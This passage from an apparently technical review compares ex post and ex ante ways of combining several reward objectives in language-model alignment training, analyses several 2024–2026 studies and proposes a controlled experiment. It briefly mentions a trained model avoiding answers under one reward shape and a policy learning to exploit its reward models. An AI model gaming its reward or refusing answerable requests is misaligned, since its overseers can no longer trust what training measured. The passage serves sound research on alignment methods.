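Two studies from 2025 did find differences between rules. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, reshaping only the harmlessness score before adding the two. The reshaped score falls twice as fast as the original below zero. Above zero it grows logarithmically, so each further gain in harmlessness counts for less. The shape follows the Inada conditions, economic assumptions under which the first piece of bread is worth far more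 than the hundredth.

A larger Gemma model judged the new model against one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the new model in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

This rule is ex post with respect to the original scores, since it applies a nonlinear function to each score before averaging, but like the sum of logarithms, it amounts to a plain sum of rescaled rewards. The experiment therefore tests a change of scale in one reward model, which a defender of the weighted sum could also accept. A plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have produced part of the gain. The results were also sensitive to the settings. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept the logarithm but removed the steeper penalty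 below zero, helpfulness dropped severely because the model often avoided answering, which is an odd effect for a milder penalty.

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined two scores for each response with a geometric mean, which they call a Cobb–Douglas function, a term from economics. Both scores reward good answers and short responses. The first, user welfare, also rewards quick reasoning. The second, the model's own "welfare", also rewards a reasoning format in which the model writes out a table of payoffs before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the geometric mean, on each score alone, and on an equally weighted sum. The four datasets covered mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and potentially harmful requests.

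The reported gain in social welfare averages 7.2% across the four datasets, compared with the best alternative on each. Social welfare here means the geometric mean, so the model trained on it had an advantage in the test.

| Dataset | Plain average of the two scores, model trained on the sum | Plain average, model trained on the geometric mean | Ex post geometric mean, same model | Ex ante geometric mean, same model |
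|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.459 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Writing | 0.589 | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.592 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Harmful requests | 0.712 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.716 |

The model trained on the geometric mean beat the model trained on the sum even when both were scored by the sum. If both runs had reached their best policies, the model trained on the sum should have won that comparison or come very close. Some of the 7.2% therefore probably reflects how well each training run went rather than which policy each rule ranks highest.

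The last two columns compare the orders. They differ by at most 0.005 for the model trained on the geometric mean and by at most 0.03 for the other five models in the study. Scoring all six models by the ex ante geometric mean leaves the same winner on every dataset and reduces the average gain from 7.2% to 6.3%. The orders nearly agree because both scores include answer quality and response length, so they tend to rise and fall together. Training in the ex ante order might still have led to a different model, but with these two scores the difference would probably have been small.

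Human raters gave the final model 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good responses. They did not rate the models trained on the sum or on a single score, so the ratings are not evidence for the geometric mean in particular.

### A Nash objective and its order

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used an objective inspired by the Nash product to address the concern that a model that adapts its style to a user's social group may also give some groups less accurate answers. Eight copies of Qwen3-4B answered the same question for users from different groups, received feedback comparing the answers, and revised them over up to four turns. Each recorded answer earned a reward for being correct and for matching the group's preferred style.

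Their derivation starts from the product of the groups' total rewards, with a small constant ε added to each. If those totals were averages over a policy's responses, this would be the ex ante Nash product. They take the logarithm and add it to the ordinary reward, which gives

(1/m) E[Σ (R_i + λ log(R_i + ε))],

where R_i is the total reward for group i, m is the number of groups and λ sets the strength of the fairness term. The logarithm is inside the average, so the objective is ex post.

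The training weights confirm this. In the derived loss, each recorded response gets its usual weight multiplied by (Q + ε)^(λ/β), where Q is the reward expected from that response and the turns after it. If λ equals β and ε is negligible, a response worth 0.2 gets twice the extra weight of one worth 0.1, while a response worth 0.9 gets only 1.125 times that of one worth 0.8. Improvements therefore matter most where a single response is poor. An ex ante weight would depend on the group's average reward, which does not appear in this fairness term. (Q does average over later turns, so the method is ex post across responses but not across what follows them.)

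A separate part of the reward does compare the groups. It subtracts a penalty for the distance between an answer's correctness score and the mean score of all the groups' answers to the same question. This penalty is ex post too, because it applies to the answers the model actually gave.

Removing either the logarithm or the penalty reduced the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, that group's accuracy was 0.773 with the full method, 0.613 without the logarithm and 0.684 without the penalty. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, it was 0.800, 0.713 and 0.743, respectively. The StereoSet result is more convincing because the test had 2,352 items, almost 400 for each of six groups. MMLU-Pro had only 420 items, about 70 per group, so the drop from 0.800 to 0.713 is about six answers.

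These results suggest that a concave ex post term can help the worst-off group, but they do not show whether it helps more than an ex ante term would, because Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model with one. They also tested the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word and so gives only one response to each prompt. Any randomising it learned would therefore not appear in the results.

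### Rules applied to averages

MaxMin-RLHF, the 2024 method that trains on whichever group has the lowest average reward, is ex ante. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of simulated user groups, whose preferences came from GPT-4. As baselines, they trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups, with ratios of first-group to second-group users from 1:1 to 10:1. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, first by the first group's preferences and then by the second's.

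| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Training on a 10:1 mixture left the minority worse off than the original model did in all three pairs. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over that baseline without lowering the majority's. The 1:1 baseline is a fairer comparison, because the two reward models behind MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal numbers of users. MaxMin-RLHF had the higher win rate in all six of these comparisons, but only by 1 to 8 points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

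Most of the gain at 10:1 probably comes from using a separate reward model for each group. On the first pair, the single reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, which is worse than guessing. An ex post minimum over two separate reward models might have protected the minority just as well, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not test one. Their smaller GPT-2 experiment also could not have distinguished ex post from ex ante aggregation. In that experiment, 80% of the users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, so a minimum in either order would favour short positive reviews, which satisfy both groups.

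Lu and Jiang (2026) found much larger differences between methods in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, which compared nine ways of training on several objectives at once. Training often kept improving the objectives that are easy to satisfy while others got worse, which they call interference. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, and 0.359 when trained on an equally weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Across the nine methods and a new one of their own, 19 of 30 runs on three small models showed interference, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. A newer Qwen3 model of similar size improved on all three objectives under most methods.

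Their general definition of a combined score is ex post, since it applies a function to each response's scores, but their pseudocode for the two classic nonlinear methods is ex ante. The Lagrangian method uses floors with multipliers that it updates from batch averages. The smooth Tchebycheff method, a soft version of maximin, raises each objective's weight in proportion to the gap between the best score seen so far and the current batch average. Nash-MTL uses "Nash" in yet another sense. It treats the objectives' gradients as bargainers that agree on the direction of the next update.

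The clearest conflict in the study was between helpfulness and conciseness in a test of instruction following. Lu and Jiang defined helpfulness as length up to 150 words and conciseness as being shorter than the average training response. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when that objective's scores stop rising along with the reward used in training.

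| Method | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 | 0.693 |
| Lagrangian | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 | 0.628 |
| COVER | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.890 | 0.714 |

The method closest to ex ante maximin has the worst ex ante minimum (last column), because the model collapsed to one-word responses. The objective cannot explain this, since training on the weighted sum found a policy with a far better minimum. Training more likely got stuck. When every sampled response is a single word, they all score the same on helpfulness, so raising the weight on helpfulness gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The two ex ante methods also differ greatly, so if one ex ante algorithm is compared with one ex post algorithm,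 the result could easily reflect differences between the algorithms rather than the effect of combining before or after averaging.

### Why different rules can look alike

The principles in Williams's experiment overlap, as their correlations showed. If a single response is best on every principle, all the rules select it, whether they are applied before or after averaging. Lu and Jiang found their widest gaps where two objectives pulled response length in opposite directions.

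Agreement between ex post rules is also weak evidence about whether the order of combining and averaging matters. Suppose the novelist could get only two responses, D, which scores (0.9, 0.5) on honesty and kindness, and E, which scores (0.4, 0.9). D has the higher sum, minimum and product, so an experiment comparing those rules ex post would find no difference. The ex ante minimum still favours a mixture. Giving D five times out of nine and E the rest of the time averages about 0.68 on both principles, whereas always giving D averages only 0.5 on kindness.

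Mismatched scales can also hide the difference between combining reward models before and after averaging. If one reward model scores nearly every response lower than the others do, taking the minimum in either order amounts to training on that model alone.

A trained policy may also randomise too little for the two orders of aggregation to give different results on a single prompt. Strong training with a weak KL penalty tends to concentrate the policy on one response. Lu and Jiang, for example, set the penalty's strength to 0.001. An ex ante objective may reward a balanced mixture that the algorithm never reaches, and the trained models would then look alike for reasons largely unrelated to the objectives' merits.

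Finally, a judge that gives one overall preference can rate two models as equal even if they never give the same response. For example, one model might always give the novelist response C, while another gives A or B with equal probability. A judge that adds up honesty and kindness always prefers the second model, while one that judges each response by its weaker quality always prefers the first. A judge that cares mainly about honesty prefers A to C and C to B, so each model wins half the comparisons. Williams asked GPT-4-Turbo only which response was better, so the result depends on how that judge combined the principles.

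### A test that would separate the orders

A direct test needs prompts on which the principles conflict. A developer could sample 50 responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them with every principle reward model on a common scale. The developer would then compute the highest minimum score across principles that a single response achieves, and the highest that a mixture of responses achieves. Prompts with a clear gap between these two values, such as the novelist's prompt with 0.4 and 0.5, would form the test set. Prompts without a gap would serve as a control, since both orders of aggregation should lead to similar models there.

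The developer would then train the same starting model twice on the same rule, once with f inside the average and once with f outside it. Both runs should use the same algorithm, the same number of sampled responses and several random seeds. They should also use several values of β, so that the developer can compare the two models at equal KL divergence. Otherwise a difference in training strength could be mistaken for an effect of the order.

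A third run can check whether the ex ante training worked. With a KL penalty, training on the rewards summed with the weights that the ex ante run converged to should reproduce the ex ante model. Lu and Jiang ran a similar test with COVER, fixing the weights at their average over the run. Instruction following fell from 0.714 to 0.676 and helpfulness rose from 0.729 to 0.764. These differences are small but suggest that the path of training matters as well as the weights.

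The evaluation should report the average score on each principle, the average of each response's lowest score, and the spread of scores between responses. For the novelist's question, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the best policies would give these results:

| Policy | Average on each principle | Average of the lower score | Standard deviation of the honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
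| Reference | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the ex post minimum | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Trained on the ex ante minimum | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Training on the ex post minimum lowers both averages and raises the typical lower score, and training on the ex ante minimum does the reverse. An experimenter who reported only averages would conclude that ex post training had damaged the model. Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step raises an objective's average score if its scores have a positive covariance with the combined score, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Under the reference policy, the covariance between honesty and the lower of the two scores is about −0.009, and by symmetry it is the same for kindness, so the result predicts that ex post training lowers both averages.

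The evaluator should sample responses at the temperature used in training, since temperature 0 would hide any mixture. Each prompt needs many responses, perhaps 20 or more. With one response per prompt, a model that randomises between bluntness and kindness for every novelist looks the same as one that is always blunt to some novelists and always kind to others. Separating the variation within prompts from the variation between them would show which kind of model the developer had trained.

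People or models other than the reward models used in training should score the final responses, because the policy may have learned to exploit those reward models. They should score each response on each principle separately, and can also give an overall preference. If the scores vary between responses with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 1,600 prompts with one response each has a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.08 between the two trained policies' averages in the table. With only the 50 prompts behind the MaxMin-RLHF win rates, the standard error would be nearly 0.06, which is too large to detect that gap reliably.
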